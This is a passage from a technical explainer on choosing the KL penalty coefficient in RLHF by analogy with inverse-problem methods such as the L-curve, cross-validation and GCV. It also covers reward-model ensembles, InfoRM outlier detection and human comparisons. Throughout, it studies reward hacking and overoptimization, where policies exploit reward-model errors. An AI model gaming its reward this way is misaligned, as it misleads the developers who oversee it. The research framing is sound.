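For each α, the method plots the logarithm of the misfit ‖Au − yδ‖ on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the solution's size ‖u‖ on the vertical axis. The curve often resembles an L. On the flat part, the penalty is strong, and weakening it improves the fit while the solution barely grows. Once the penalty is weak, the curve is steep, and weakening the penalty more makes the solution much larger with little improvement in fit, because the inversion amplifies noise. Per Christian Hansen, who popularized the method in the 1990s, argued that the corner roughly balances the bias from the penalty against the amplified noise. Because both axes are logarithmic, a change of units shifts the curve without changing its shape.

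Kindermann and Raik (2019), in *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator*, define the corner as the point of maximum curvature. With κ = ln ‖Au − yδ‖² and χ = ln ‖u‖², both functions of α, the curvature is

(χ″κ′ − χ′κ″) / (χ′² + κ′²)^(3/2).

For Tikhonov regularization, they show that only one part of this expression can become large, namely η/(α|η′|), where η = ‖u‖². The corner therefore lies roughly where a given percentage change in α has the least effect on the size of the solution.

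The L-curve for the earlier system with two unknowns and measurements (1, 0.06) has a clear corner. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.005 cuts the misfit from 0.109 to 0.059, while the solution's size rises only from 0.91 to 1.00. Lowering α further to 0.0001 raises the size to 3.16, mostly by amplifying noise in the weak component. The curvature peaks near α = 0.005, where the typical error is 0.99, almost as low as the 0.98 at the best α. The misfit there is also close to the true noise of 0.05, even though finding the corner doesn't require knowing the noise level.

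Quasi-optimality, another heuristic rule, tries a decreasing sequence of values of α and picks the one where the solution changes least from one value to the next. The Hanke–Raus rule minimizes the misfit divided by √α. Clason explains that all these heuristic rules in some way estimate the noise level from the misfit and then use it much as the discrepancy principle would.

### Bakushinskii's veto

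A 1985 theorem known as Bakushinskii's veto limits what any such rule can guarantee. Suppose a regularization method recovers the exact solution from exact data as α goes to zero, and a rule chooses α from the data alone. If the method with this rule converges to the true solution whenever the noise level goes to zero, for every solution and every form of noise, then the inverse of A must be continuous. If A has infinitely many singular values shrinking toward zero, its inverse is not continuous, so no such rule exists in that case.

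Clason gives a short proof. The rule's choice depends only on the measurements, so it is the same whether or not they contain noise. Exact data satisfy every bound on the noise, however small, so a convergent rule must return the exact solution for them. If a sequence of exact data y1, y2, … approaches exact data y, the rule therefore returns the exact solution for each member of the sequence. But each member is also a noisy version of y, with noise that shrinks to zero along the sequence, so these solutions must approach the solution for y. The exact solution therefore depends continuously on the data.

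The two-unknown system shows the ambiguity behind the proof. The measurements (1, 0.06) came from a true solution of (1, 1) and an error of 0.05, but a true solution of (1, 6) would give the same measurements with no error. The L-curve gives α = 0.005 in both cases, which shrinks the 6 to about 0.12. Knowing the noise level would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

The veto does not apply to this system, or to any other finite one with a unique solution, because noise amplification is bounded. Even plain inversion converges for such systems as the noise goes to zero. This convergence is of little use at a fixed noise level, and Clason points out that heuristic rules for finite problems necessarily depend on the dimension.

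### When heuristic rules work

The veto concerns the worst case, in which the noise looks like data that some solution could have produced. Random noise usually doesn't look like this, because the operators in these problems smooth their input. Exact data therefore have very little in the weakly measured components, while random noise affects all of them. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) likewise notes that heuristic rules often work when the noisy data lie outside the set on which the inverse is defined.

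Kindermann and Raik (2018), in *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise*, make this precise. If the i-th squared singular value falls like i^(−p) and the i-th squared noise component like i^(−q), their condition holds when q < p + 1. White noise has equal strength in every component, so q = 0 and the condition holds. The squared components of exact data, if they follow a power law, must fall faster than i^(−p−1), so the condition excludes noise that decays fast enough to be mistaken for exact data. Under conditions of this kind, quasi-optimality and several related rules converge. *Hanke-Raus heuristic rule for variational regularization in Banach spaces* (2016) covers more general penalties and also needs extra conditions on the noisy data. *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems* (2022) mentions another option, which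 is to repeat the measurements and estimate the noise level from their spread.

The L-curve method itself has weaker support. In 1996 Curtis Vogel showed that, for a class of problems with random noise, the method's solutions fail to converge as the number of measurements grows. The same year Martin Hanke constructed an example in which the chosen α shrinks too quickly as the noise decreases, so the solutions diverge. In 2019 Kindermann and Raik wrote that the usual convergence analysis does not seem to apply to the original L-curve method. They proved convergence for a simplified version, again with restrictions on the noise.

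In tests, these rules often work well but sometimes fail badly. Raus and Hämarik (2017), in *Heuristic parameter choice in Tikhonov method from minimizers of the quasi-optimality function*, tried several of them on ten standard problems. They counted a run as a failure when its error was more than 100 times the smallest that any α could achieve. Quasi-optimality's average error was at most 1.57 times the smallest on nine of the problems, but it failed in 66.7% of runs on the tenth, called "heat". A version of the L-curve rule that minimizes the product of misfit and solution size failed in 44.2% of runs on one problem and occasionally on four others. The Hanke–Raus rule never failed, but its errors were about twice those of quasi-optimality on most problems. They add that it is difficult to judge, without further information, whether the chosen parameter is good.

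### Plotting proxy reward against KL

In fine-tuning, proxy reward can take the place of the misfit as the quantity that improves when the penalty weakens, and KL can take the place of the solution's size. For tilted policies, the curve of proxy reward against KL has slope β, which falls as KL rises, so the curve is concave. Its second derivative is −β³/Var(r̂), with the variance taken over the current policy's answers. At a given β, the curve therefore bends most sharply when the policy's answers all score nearly the same, which leaves little proxy reward to gain.

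Some reward–KL curves have no corner. If proxy scores are Gaussian under the reference policy with standard deviation σ̂, the gain in proxy reward is σ̂·√(2K), where K is the KL in nats. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope ½. On ordinary axes the curvature is greatest at K = 0, so choosing the point of greatest curvature would mean not training. Gao and colleagues found real curves close to this shape, and *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar observation by Bai and colleagues (2022).

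### The same curve with a different best coefficient

Even if the curve has a corner, we can't infer anything about gold reward from it. In the earlier three-answer example, the reward model scored the first two answers correctly but gave +3 to the third, which was worth −2. Now suppose the third answer really is worth +3 and everything else is unchanged.

| β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward if third answer is worth −2 | Gold reward if third answer is worth +3 |
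|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 1.03 |
| 1/3 | 3.45 | 2.05 | −0.69 | 2.05 |
| 0.2 | 6.76 | 2.97 | −1.96 | 2.97 |

The first three columns apply to both cases because the tilted policy depends only on π0, r̂ and β. But the best β is about 0.7 in the first case and zero in the second, where the reward model is perfect. Any rule that chooses β from the curve alone gives the same value in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

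On logarithmic axes, this curve is nearly straight up to about 6 nats. It bends sharply only near its end at 6.9 nats, where the policy gives the third answer almost every time and proxy reward saturates. This corner need not be where the proxy stops being trustworthy. A policy there is close to the best possible if the third answer's true reward is +3 and close to the worst possible if it is −2.

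Quasi-optimality does no better. When β changes by a small fixed percentage, the tilted policy changes by an amount roughly proportional to √Var(r̂)/β. In this example, as β decreases from ∞, that amount rises from zero to a maximum near β = 0.3, then falls back toward zero. The policy is therefore most stable at very large and very small β, whatever the gold reward is.

This argument is a deduction from the formula for the tilted policy, not a published theorem. It also applies to any other statistic computed only from the policy's probabilities and the proxy scores, such as the variance of the scores or the entropy of the policy.

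As in the proof of Bakushinskii's veto, two different truths produce identical observations. However, the veto applies to infinite-dimensional problems in the limit of vanishing noise, while the argument about β holds with only three answers and no limit. In an inverse problem, a heuristic rule can get around the veto by using the traces that random noise leaves in the data to estimate the noise's size. This approach doesn't carry over to β, because the gold reward can affect the proxy–KL curve only through r̂, so the curve doesn't show where r̂ is wrong.

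The curve could still be useful if reward models tended to fail in a recognizable way. In the table, proxy reward more than doubles between 0.33 and 3.45 nats as the rare third answer takes over. If such late surges usually came with falling gold reward, they could serve as a warning. Developers would have to measure gold reward on many runs to establish this, and the pattern might not hold for a new reward model.

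### Trying many coefficients after one training run

Drawing the curve normally takes a separate training run for each β. Decoding-time realignment, the method of Liu, Guo and colleagues, approximates the other policies from a single trained one. Suppose π is the tilted policy at β. Its ratio to the reference policy, π/π0, is proportional to exp(r̂/β). Raising that ratio to the power λ gives exp(λr̂/β), so the tilted policy at β/λ is

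π0(y) · (π(y)/π0(y))^λ, rescaled to sum to one.

In the earlier two-answer example, the policy at β = 1 answers A 73% of the time. With λ = 2, the formula gives 88%, which is exactly what the tilted policy gives at β = 0.5. Setting λ = 0 recovers the reference policy, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained policy.

A language model cannot rescale probabilities over all possible texts, so the method applies the formula to one token at a time. Both models compute logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. The method adds λ times the trained model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, then converts the result to probabilities. This is approximate because the exact formula would also weight each token by the continuations it makes possible. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead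 but performed worse.

The first experiment used a deliberately crude reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a small model with β = 0.1, then compared realigned versions of it with models trained from scratch with other values of β. The two groups earned similar rewards and had similar length distributions. As the length reward rose, summary quality fell in both groups, as judged by Google's PaLM 2.

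A more realistic test used Reddit posts and a reward model learned from human preferences. The researchers took one model trained at β = 0.1, produced realigned versions for coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01, and used PaLM 2 to compare their summaries on 1,000 test posts. The win rates of realigned and retrained models generally agreed well, even with extrapolation. The realigned versions' results suggested that 0.1 was too strong a penalty, and retraining with smaller coefficients confirmed it. A second measure was how often a model gave higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred. On this measure, the gap between realigned and retrained models widened as λ grew and the coefficient shrank. The method is therefore more trustworthy for coefficients near or above the trained one than for much smaller ones.

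The choice of β can also depend on the evaluation. Zephyr-7B is an open chat model trained using direct preference optimization with β = 0.1. Realigned versions suggested that doubling β to 0.2 would lower its score only slightly on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. When the model was retrained at 0.2, its MT-Bench score was 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, but its accuracy on grade-school math problems was 30.0% instead of 12.7%, closer to the reference model's 36.5%.

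Decoding-time realignment can produce a proxy–KL curve without training a model for each coefficient, but the answers still have to be evaluated. In these experiments, the evidence for a better coefficient came from evaluations with PaLM 2, GPT-4 and the mathematics problems, not from the shape of the curve. A sensible approach, suggested by Liu, Guo and colleagues, is to narrow the range with realigned models and then retrain only at the most promising values. Retraining is a useful check because the method assumes that policies are close to their theoretical optimum, and in practice trained policies often are not.

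### Outliers in the reward model's internal representation

A signal based on the content of the answers would be more informative than the curve. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds one from a modified reward model, which compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, its latent representation, and computes the score from that. Training rewards representations that predict people's preferences and penalizes any other information they carry about the answer. This method, called an information bottleneck, is meant to remove irrelevant features such as length.

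The researchers found that overoptimized answers tend to lie far from the reference policy's answers in this latent space. Their Cluster Separation Index measures this separation by clustering the tuned policy's answers in the latent space and finding the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the reference policy. The index is the sum of these distances, each multiplied by the number of answers in its cluster, so comparisons between policies need the same number of answers from each.

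During training against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared, and stayed high. GPT-4 separately labelled answers as overoptimized if they were excessively cautious, ignored the user's intent or repeated themselves, and most of the answers it flagged were outliers. The pattern held across 16 datasets. Outliers in a standard reward model's latent space, however, were not a reliable sign of overoptimization. A developer training against a standard reward model can still use the index, but has to train an InfoRM model as well to compute it.

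The index does not measure gold reward. In the three-answer example, the third answer is rare under the reference policy and could easily be an outlier, but the index would be the same whether that answer's gold reward was −2 or +3. The index is useful because outliers have been found to be usually bad, much as heuristic rules depend on noise having a typical form. That finding is based on GPT-4's judgments about known kinds of failure. A policy that discovered an unusual but better way of answering might also raise the index.

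*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces the clusters with a statistical test. The test uses each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the reference policy's answers, which scales distance by how much those answers vary in each direction. If the latent representations are Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so each answer can be given a p-value. The new measure is the share of answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. Reward-hacked answers had much larger distances in experiments with four language models and 15 datasets.

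The same distance can also replace KL as the penalty during training. With Llama 2 7B, the resulting policy beat a KL-penalized one in 57% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost in 13%, according to GPT-4. On harmlessness prompts, it won in 30% and lost in 24%. The new penalty has its own coefficient, so developers who adopt it still have to choose its strength.

In their 2024 experiments, Miao, Zhang and colleagues compared the index across settings of the information bottleneck, whose weight they also call β, and found that it was lowest at the settings with the best results. They also propose stopping a run when the index changes by more than ten times its average previous change, but acknowledge that it lags somewhat and requires generating answers to test prompts. They did not use the index to choose the KL coefficient. They trained policies against a standard reward model at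 five values of the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.0001, and GPT-4 compared each policy with the InfoRM policy. The policy trained at 0.001 did best, beating the InfoRM policy on 19.5% of helpfulness prompts, compared with 11.2% at 0.1 and 14.3% at 0.0001.

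## Cross-validation and held-out preferences

The L-curve cannot choose β because its only evidence about quality is the reward model's own scores. Cross-validation, the third classical method, tests each fit on data that was not used to produce it. A developer could hold back some comparisons before training the reward model and use them as separate evidence of what people prefer.

### Leaving out one measurement

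Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one measurement, solves the Tikhonov problem with the rest, and records the error in predicting the missing one. After doing this for all n measurements, it picks the α with the smallest average squared error.

Nobody has to solve n separate problems, because the Tikhonov fit is linear in the data. The fitted values are ŷ = Hy, where

H = A(AᵀA + αI)^(−1)Aᵀ

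is the influence matrix. Its diagonal entry h_i, the leverage, is the amount by which fitted value i moves when measurement i rises by one unit. Let p_i be the prediction of measurement i from the others. If p_i replaced y_i in the data, refitting would change nothing, since the fit to the others already passes through p_i. Linearity then gives p_i = ŷ_i + h_i·(p_i − y_i), and rearranging gives

y_i − p_i = (y_i − ŷ_i)/(1 − h_i).

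One fit therefore yields all n errors, as Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows for ridge regression, the statisticians' name for Tikhonov regularization.

The method doesn't require knowing the noise level. The noise in the left-out measurement is independent of the prediction, so it adds the same amount to the expected squared error at every α and doesn't change which α minimizes that error.

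Leave-one-out cross-validation can fail, as it does for the earlier system with two unknowns, which has singular values 1 and 0.01 and measurements (1, 0.06). If we leave out the second measurement, the remaining data contain no information about the weak component, so Tikhonov regularization sets it to zero and predicts 0 for the missing value. The error is 0.06 for every α. If we leave out the first measurement instead, the error again doesn't depend on α, so the cross-validation score is the same for every α and can't be used to choose one.

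### Generalized cross-validation

Multiplying the data and the operator by a rotation matrix keeps all the information and leaves white noise white, but it changes the leave-one-out score. Wahba (2013), in *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment*, recalls the solution, which came to her probably while she was trying to explain something to students. One rotates the data until every leverage is the same, then leaves one out. In practice this means replacing each h_i by the average leverage, tr(H)/n, where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, proposed the resulting rule for ridge regression. It minimizes

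GCV(α) = (1/n)·‖y − Hy‖² / (1 − tr(H)/n)².

The trace is the effective degrees of freedom, the number of parameters that the data effectively determine. For Tikhonov regularization, it is the sum of the filter factors. A flexible fit has a small misfit partly because it fits the noise, and the denominator corrects for that.

In the example, the rotated measurements are the sum and difference of the original ones, each divided by √2. GCV is smallest at α = 0.0035, where the fit has 1.02 effective degrees of freedom, compared with 2 at α = 0. If the error in the weak measurement is −0.05 instead of +0.05, GCV is smallest at α = 0.0015. The value with the smallest mean squared error was 0.0025, so GCV comes close both times without using the noise level of 0.05. Some of this accuracy is luck, because two measurements are far too few for the theory behind GCV.

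Craven and Wahba compared generalized cross-validation (GCV) with an unbiased estimate of the prediction error that requires the noise variance. GCV doesn't require the noise variance, but both methods target error in the predicted measurements rather than in the unknown itself. The difference between these two errors matters more in fine-tuning.

### Held-out comparisons cannot rank coefficients

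The GCV formula requires an influence matrix, which a tuned policy doesn't have. The reward model's scores depend nonlinearly on the labels, the tilt exponentiates those scores, and the policy outputs text rather than a fitted value for each label. Binary preference labels alone would not rule out the method, since *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff and the Randomized GACV*, by Wahba, Lin and colleagues, extended it to models that estimate class probabilities.

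Ordinary cross-validation doesn't need linearity, since a developer can retrain without some comparisons and test on them. Using it to choose β requires a way to predict from the policy which answer people prefer. The natural choice is the implicit reward from DPO, but β then cancels out, as with DPO's training loss. Every tilted policy implies the reward model's own score gaps, so every β gets the same held-out loss. A developer can use held-out comparisons to choose the reward model's settings, such as the penalty λ on its scores, but not to choose β. Real policies only approximate the tilted policy, so their losses would differ slightly, but those differences would mostly reflect how well the training converged.

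β does change which answers the policy gives, so the test has to judge answers. The held-out data contain answers from an earlier model, usually the reference policy or something close to it. A policy a few nats away rarely gives them.

### How quickly reference data run out

Weighting the reference policy's answers by w = π(y)/π0(y) corrects for the shift in principle, but it reduces the effective sample size. For n gold-scored answers, the effective sample size is about n divided by the average of w² under the reference policy, the form used in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020).

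For Gaussian proxy scores with mean 0 and standard deviation ŝ, the tilt at t = 1/β has weights exp(t·r̂ − t²ŝ²/2) and a KL divergence of t²ŝ²/2. The average squared weight is exp(t²ŝ²), which is exp(2·KL). The effective sample size is therefore

n·exp(−2·KL).

Best-of-n is less demanding. It gives an answer whose proxy score is at percentile u (between 0 and 1) the weight n·u^(n−1). The average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. With 10,000 gold-scored answers, the two cases compare as follows.

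| KL (nats) | Effective samples, Gaussian tilt | Effective samples, best-of-n | n for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 2,900 | 6 |
| 2 | 180 | 1,000 | 19 |
| 3 | 25 | 370 | 54 |
| 5 | below 1 | 50 | 402 |

The average squared importance weight is at least exp(KL) (*Importance Sampling*, 2015), so reweighting reduces the effective sample size by at least that factor for any policy. Best-of-n is close to this minimum.

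These figures are rough. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the standard formula rests on so many approximations that it can hardly be called reasonable. For example, it ignores what is being averaged. For jointly Gaussian rewards with correlation ρ, a short calculation shows that the large-sample variance of the gold-reward estimate is 1 + 2ρ²·KL times what the formula implies. At 3 nats and ρ = 0.9, the 10,000 scores are then worth about four fresh answers rather than 25.

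Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a more encouraging result in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They show that a sample of about exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. At 3 nats that is only 20 answers, and 10,000 would suffice up to about 9 nats. But a sample just above this size guarantees little precision. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses their theorem to derive an error inversely proportional to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as many answers.

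*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a practical estimator based on reweighting. It predicts the gain in one reward from tilting toward another at any β, using only scored answers from the reference policy. (The printed definition swaps the two rewards in one term.) In tests on summarization and safety, fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were typically enough, though convergence was slower at small β. Those tests measured the same reward that the tilt maximized, so they don't show how well the method would find a peak in gold reward. A large reward model could score 1,000 answers per prompt, but this would be impractical for people.

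### Scoring with a second preference model

Held-out comparisons become more useful when a developer trains a second reward model on them, because that model can score any answer, including the tuned policy's. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and trained separate reward models, which they call preference models, on each half. They then trained policies against a model from one half and scored the policies' answers with models from the other.

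The experiments used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, policies of all seven sizes were trained against a 52-billion-parameter preference model. In the other, each policy was trained against a preference model of its own size. Seven other preference models, one of each size, then scored every policy, which gave 49 evaluations per set of runs.

In all cases the two scores agreed closely early in training, then diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. In the main example this happened after about 150,000 training samples. Larger preference models were more robust. Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient at 0.001 throughout, so small that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The experiment therefore tests how long to train rather than how large β should be, but the same design works for comparing policies trained with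 different coefficients.

Under simple assumptions, the second score can catch errors specific to the first model but not errors the two models share. Suppose the first model's score is r + b + e1 and the second's is r + b + e2, where r is the gold reward, b is the shared error, and e1 and e2 come from the particular comparisons in each half of the data. Training favors answers with high e1 but does not select on e2, which averages out over possible draws of the second half. The second score therefore tracks r + b.

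The point where the two scores diverge is therefore a poor choice for β. With independent Gaussian errors, the gap grows from the start, even though gold reward never falls. The β with the highest second score is a better choice, and it is the right one if b is harmless. In the earlier glitch example, however, both halves would probably contain too few glitches to correct the error, and if both models score the glitch at +2, their scores never diverge.

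Another drawback of splitting is that the reward model being optimized learns from only half the data. Leaving out one comparison barely changes the fit, but a reward model trained on all the comparisons would probably be more accurate than one trained on half of them, and might have a different scale. The β that suits the half-data model could be too high for the full-data model.

Bai and colleagues warned that the two preference models might fail in the same way. They also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy, and the resulting ratings did not match the models' predictions.

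### Why reward models share errors

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) suggest that shared pretraining is one reason reward models fail in the same ways. The reward models trained on the two halves in the earlier experiment had base models with the same pretraining data, so comparing them may understate reward hacking. To measure this effect, the researchers pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. Fine-tuning each copy five times gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

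The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the largest size on Reddit summaries. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. When one model picked a best answer, models from the same pretraining run also rated it too highly, while models from other runs rated it significantly lower. This difference persisted in larger models.

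The comparisons constrain a reward model's scores only near the answers they cover. Elsewhere, the scores depend on how the model generalizes from those comparisons, using features it learned in pretraining. Reward models with the same pretrained base share these features, so they tend to generalize alike. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the models agreed less on how to rank a policy's answers as reinforcement learning went on, particularly with a small KL coefficient.

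### What ensembles change

If reward models err differently, combining them should cancel some errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, which is about how often human annotators disagree.

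For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious ways of combining the models' scores showed no overoptimization, but taking the mean did lead to overoptimization with noisy labels.

In the PPO experiments with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a β of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which reduced performance considerably. With a cautious ensemble, 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. A coefficient tuned for one reward model could thus be 20 times too large for an ensemble trained on the same data.

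Eisenstein and colleagues got less hopeful results with human preference data. They trained one policy roughly to convergence at each of several KL coefficients and scored the results with a larger reward model. With single reward models, this score often fell as the penalty weakened. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs (pretraining ensembles) did best, and ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning (fine-tuning ensembles) came in between. In best-of-n on summarization with the largest reward models, the win rate over the reference policy was 90% for pretraining ensembles, 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for a single model.

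All members of the ensemble shared some errors. When trained for helpfulness, the policy wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy led the policy to leave numbers out of them. Ensemble members disagree most near the boundary between good and bad answers. Far from the training data, they can all be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is not evidence that β is safe.

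The amount of reward hacking measured also depended on the evaluator. It was higher with a prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not been trained on the preference data, than with the larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Choosing β using only the larger reward model would therefore tend to give too small a value.

Later work has reduced the compute that ensembles need and clarified their limit. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three output layers on one shared network and matched the gold reward achieved with three separate models. Since the three outputs share almost all of the network, they seem unlikely to reveal errors that come from pretraining. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that, for bounded rewards, the gold reward of a policy tuned on the average of m reward models approaches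 that of a policy tuned on their long-run mean, at a rate of 1/√m. If that mean is biased, adding more models only brings the policy closer to the biased result.

Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which an ensemble must also account for. The constant doesn't matter when the ensemble averages its models' scores, but the minimum would tend to come from whichever model had the lowest constant. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

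### Calibration on gold rewards

Khalaf and colleagues accept the need for gold labels and try to use them efficiently. Their algorithm for finding the best selection strength, HedgeTune, needs gold scores for only one set of answers sampled from the reference policy, so the scores can come from a model too expensive for routine use.

The algorithm first replaces each proxy score by its percentile u among the reference policy's answers. Let g(u) be the average gold reward at percentile u. Best-of-n picks an answer at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so its gold reward is the integral of g(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

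∫ g(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

HedgeTune solves this numerically and rounds n to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, which picks at random but favors high scores, the corresponding condition is the covariance condition introduced earlier.

Suppose the gold reward at proxy percentile u, scaled from 0 to 1, is g(u) = u − 0.5·u^20. It rises until the 89th percentile, then falls to 0.5 at the highest proxy score. Under best-of-n sampling, the average gold reward is n/(n + 1) − 0.5·n/(n + 20), which peaks at 0.75 when n = 8. The average is 0.48 for the reference policy and 0.57 at n = 100. If the proxy scores were equal to the percentiles, the tilted policy with the highest average gold reward would have β of about 0.11.

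The search relies on the theorem that gold reward has at most one turning point, but the earlier four-answer example contradicts that theorem. The conclusion still holds for best-of-n and tilted policies if g rises and then falls only once, as it does here. Otherwise the condition can have several roots, so it is safer to compute gold reward over the whole range.

In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, HedgeTune found the peak for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws the number of samples at random. With trained reward models, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak gold reward without the later decline. Where the proxy was always at odds with the gold reward, the reference policy itself was the best choice. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, likewise found that softer selection helps most when the reward model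 is poor.

When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference policy is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same average proxy reward. Khalaf and colleagues therefore suggest using Best-of-Poisson to move between policies without fine-tuning a new one for each value of β.

This carries over to training only partly. Raw reward scores are not uniform, so a setting found on percentiles can't be used as β for the raw scores. One has to either train on the percentiles too or reweight the gold-scored answers by exp(r̂/β). Either way, the calibration uses only answers from the reference policy, and the effective sample size limits how far from that policy it is reliable.

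Training also may not produce the tilted policy. In the experiments in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, best-of-n came close to the highest possible reward at every KL, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO) fell substantially below it. Calibration takes little compute and is still useful for rejecting a bad reward model before training or finding a starting value for β, but the final choice requires answers from the trained policies.

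### Fresh comparisons for each candidate

A developer can train a policy at each of several coefficients and ask people to compare the answers they generate. Under the reinforcement-learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, a policy at half or twice the best KL keeps at least 92% of the possible gain. Adjacent candidates can therefore differ in KL by a factor of four, as long as the best KL lies within their range. With Gaussian scores, KL is proportional to 1/β², so halving β each time gives this spacing. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, coefficients of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 would put the tilted policies at about 0.8, 3, 12, 50 and 200 nats. Real runs will reach different KL values, so the developer should record them and fill any large gaps. Decoding-time realignment can narrow the range first.

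The labellers then see new prompts, each with one answer from each of two policies, in random order. The number of comparisons depends on how small a difference matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate p at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

(0.98 + 0.84·√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

comparisons. A developer who only wants to pick the better policy can do with far fewer.

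| True win rate of the better policy | Comparisons to detect the difference | Chance that 1,000 comparisons favour the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | nearly 100% |
| 55% | 780 | over 99% |
| 52% | 4,900 | 90% |
| 51% | 19,600 | 74% |

Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes 4,900 comparisons, but 1,000 are enough to identify the better policy nine times out of ten, and a wrong choice loses little. If labellers flip a quarter of their judgments at random, a true win rate of 52% appears as 51%, and the number of comparisons needed to distinguish it from 50% rises to 19,600.

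Comparing two candidates directly takes the fewest labels. If the developer compares each with the reference policy on separate prompts and finds win rates of 52% and 50%, telling these apart takes about 9,800 comparisons per policy, or four times as many labels in total as a direct comparison. When comparing directly, the developer can start at the largest β and test each policy against the one with the next smaller β, stopping when the weaker penalty loses. Five candidates then need at most 4,000 labels at 1,000 per pair. This stopping rule assumes that quality has a single peak as β decreases, so testing one more candidate after the first loss is worthwhile.

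Choosing the policy with the highest measured win rate biases that win rate upward. If five policies were each compared 1,000 times with an opponent of equal quality, their true win rates would all be 50%, but the highest measured rate would average 51.8%. A fresh batch of comparisons for the chosen policy removes this bias. A second training run at the same β is also worthwhile, because differences between random seeds can easily exceed two percentage points, and with only one run they can't be distinguished from the effect of β.

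A language model can replace some of the labellers, preferably one that wasn't trained on the reward model's preference data. People should still read many answers from the chosen policy side by side, because comparisons of single answers would not reveal that a policy opens nearly every story with the same line.

The labels can also be used to retrain the reward model, since they cover answers that the original comparisons missed. Bai and colleagues retrained their preference models and policies about once a week, using comparisons of their latest policies' answers. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose preference model was trained on a mixture that included such comparisons. However, comparisons used for retraining can no longer be used for testing, and a new reward model may need a different β.

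## Setting the KL budget from the amount of preference data

Collecting new comparisons for every candidate policy is the most reliable way to choose β, but it takes the most work. At the other extreme, a developer could set the KL budget before training, using only the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Researchers on inverse problems call this an a priori rule. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) distinguishes a priori rules, which use only the noise level δ, from a posteriori rules like the discrepancy principle, which also use the measurements.

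An a priori rule usually sets how fast the penalty should weaken as the data improve, but not its actual strength. For example, the earlier convergence conditions for Tikhonov regularization allow both α = δ and α = 100δ. The formulas with the best error bounds also require knowing how smooth the unknown is, even when the data are random samples and the sample size replaces δ. *Convergence analysis of Tikhonov regularization for non-linear statistical inverse learning problems* (2019) sets α from the sample size and the smoothness, then notes that practitioners need a data-dependent rule.

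A developer does know the number of comparisons, M, and Aouad and colleagues base their rule for the KL budget on it.

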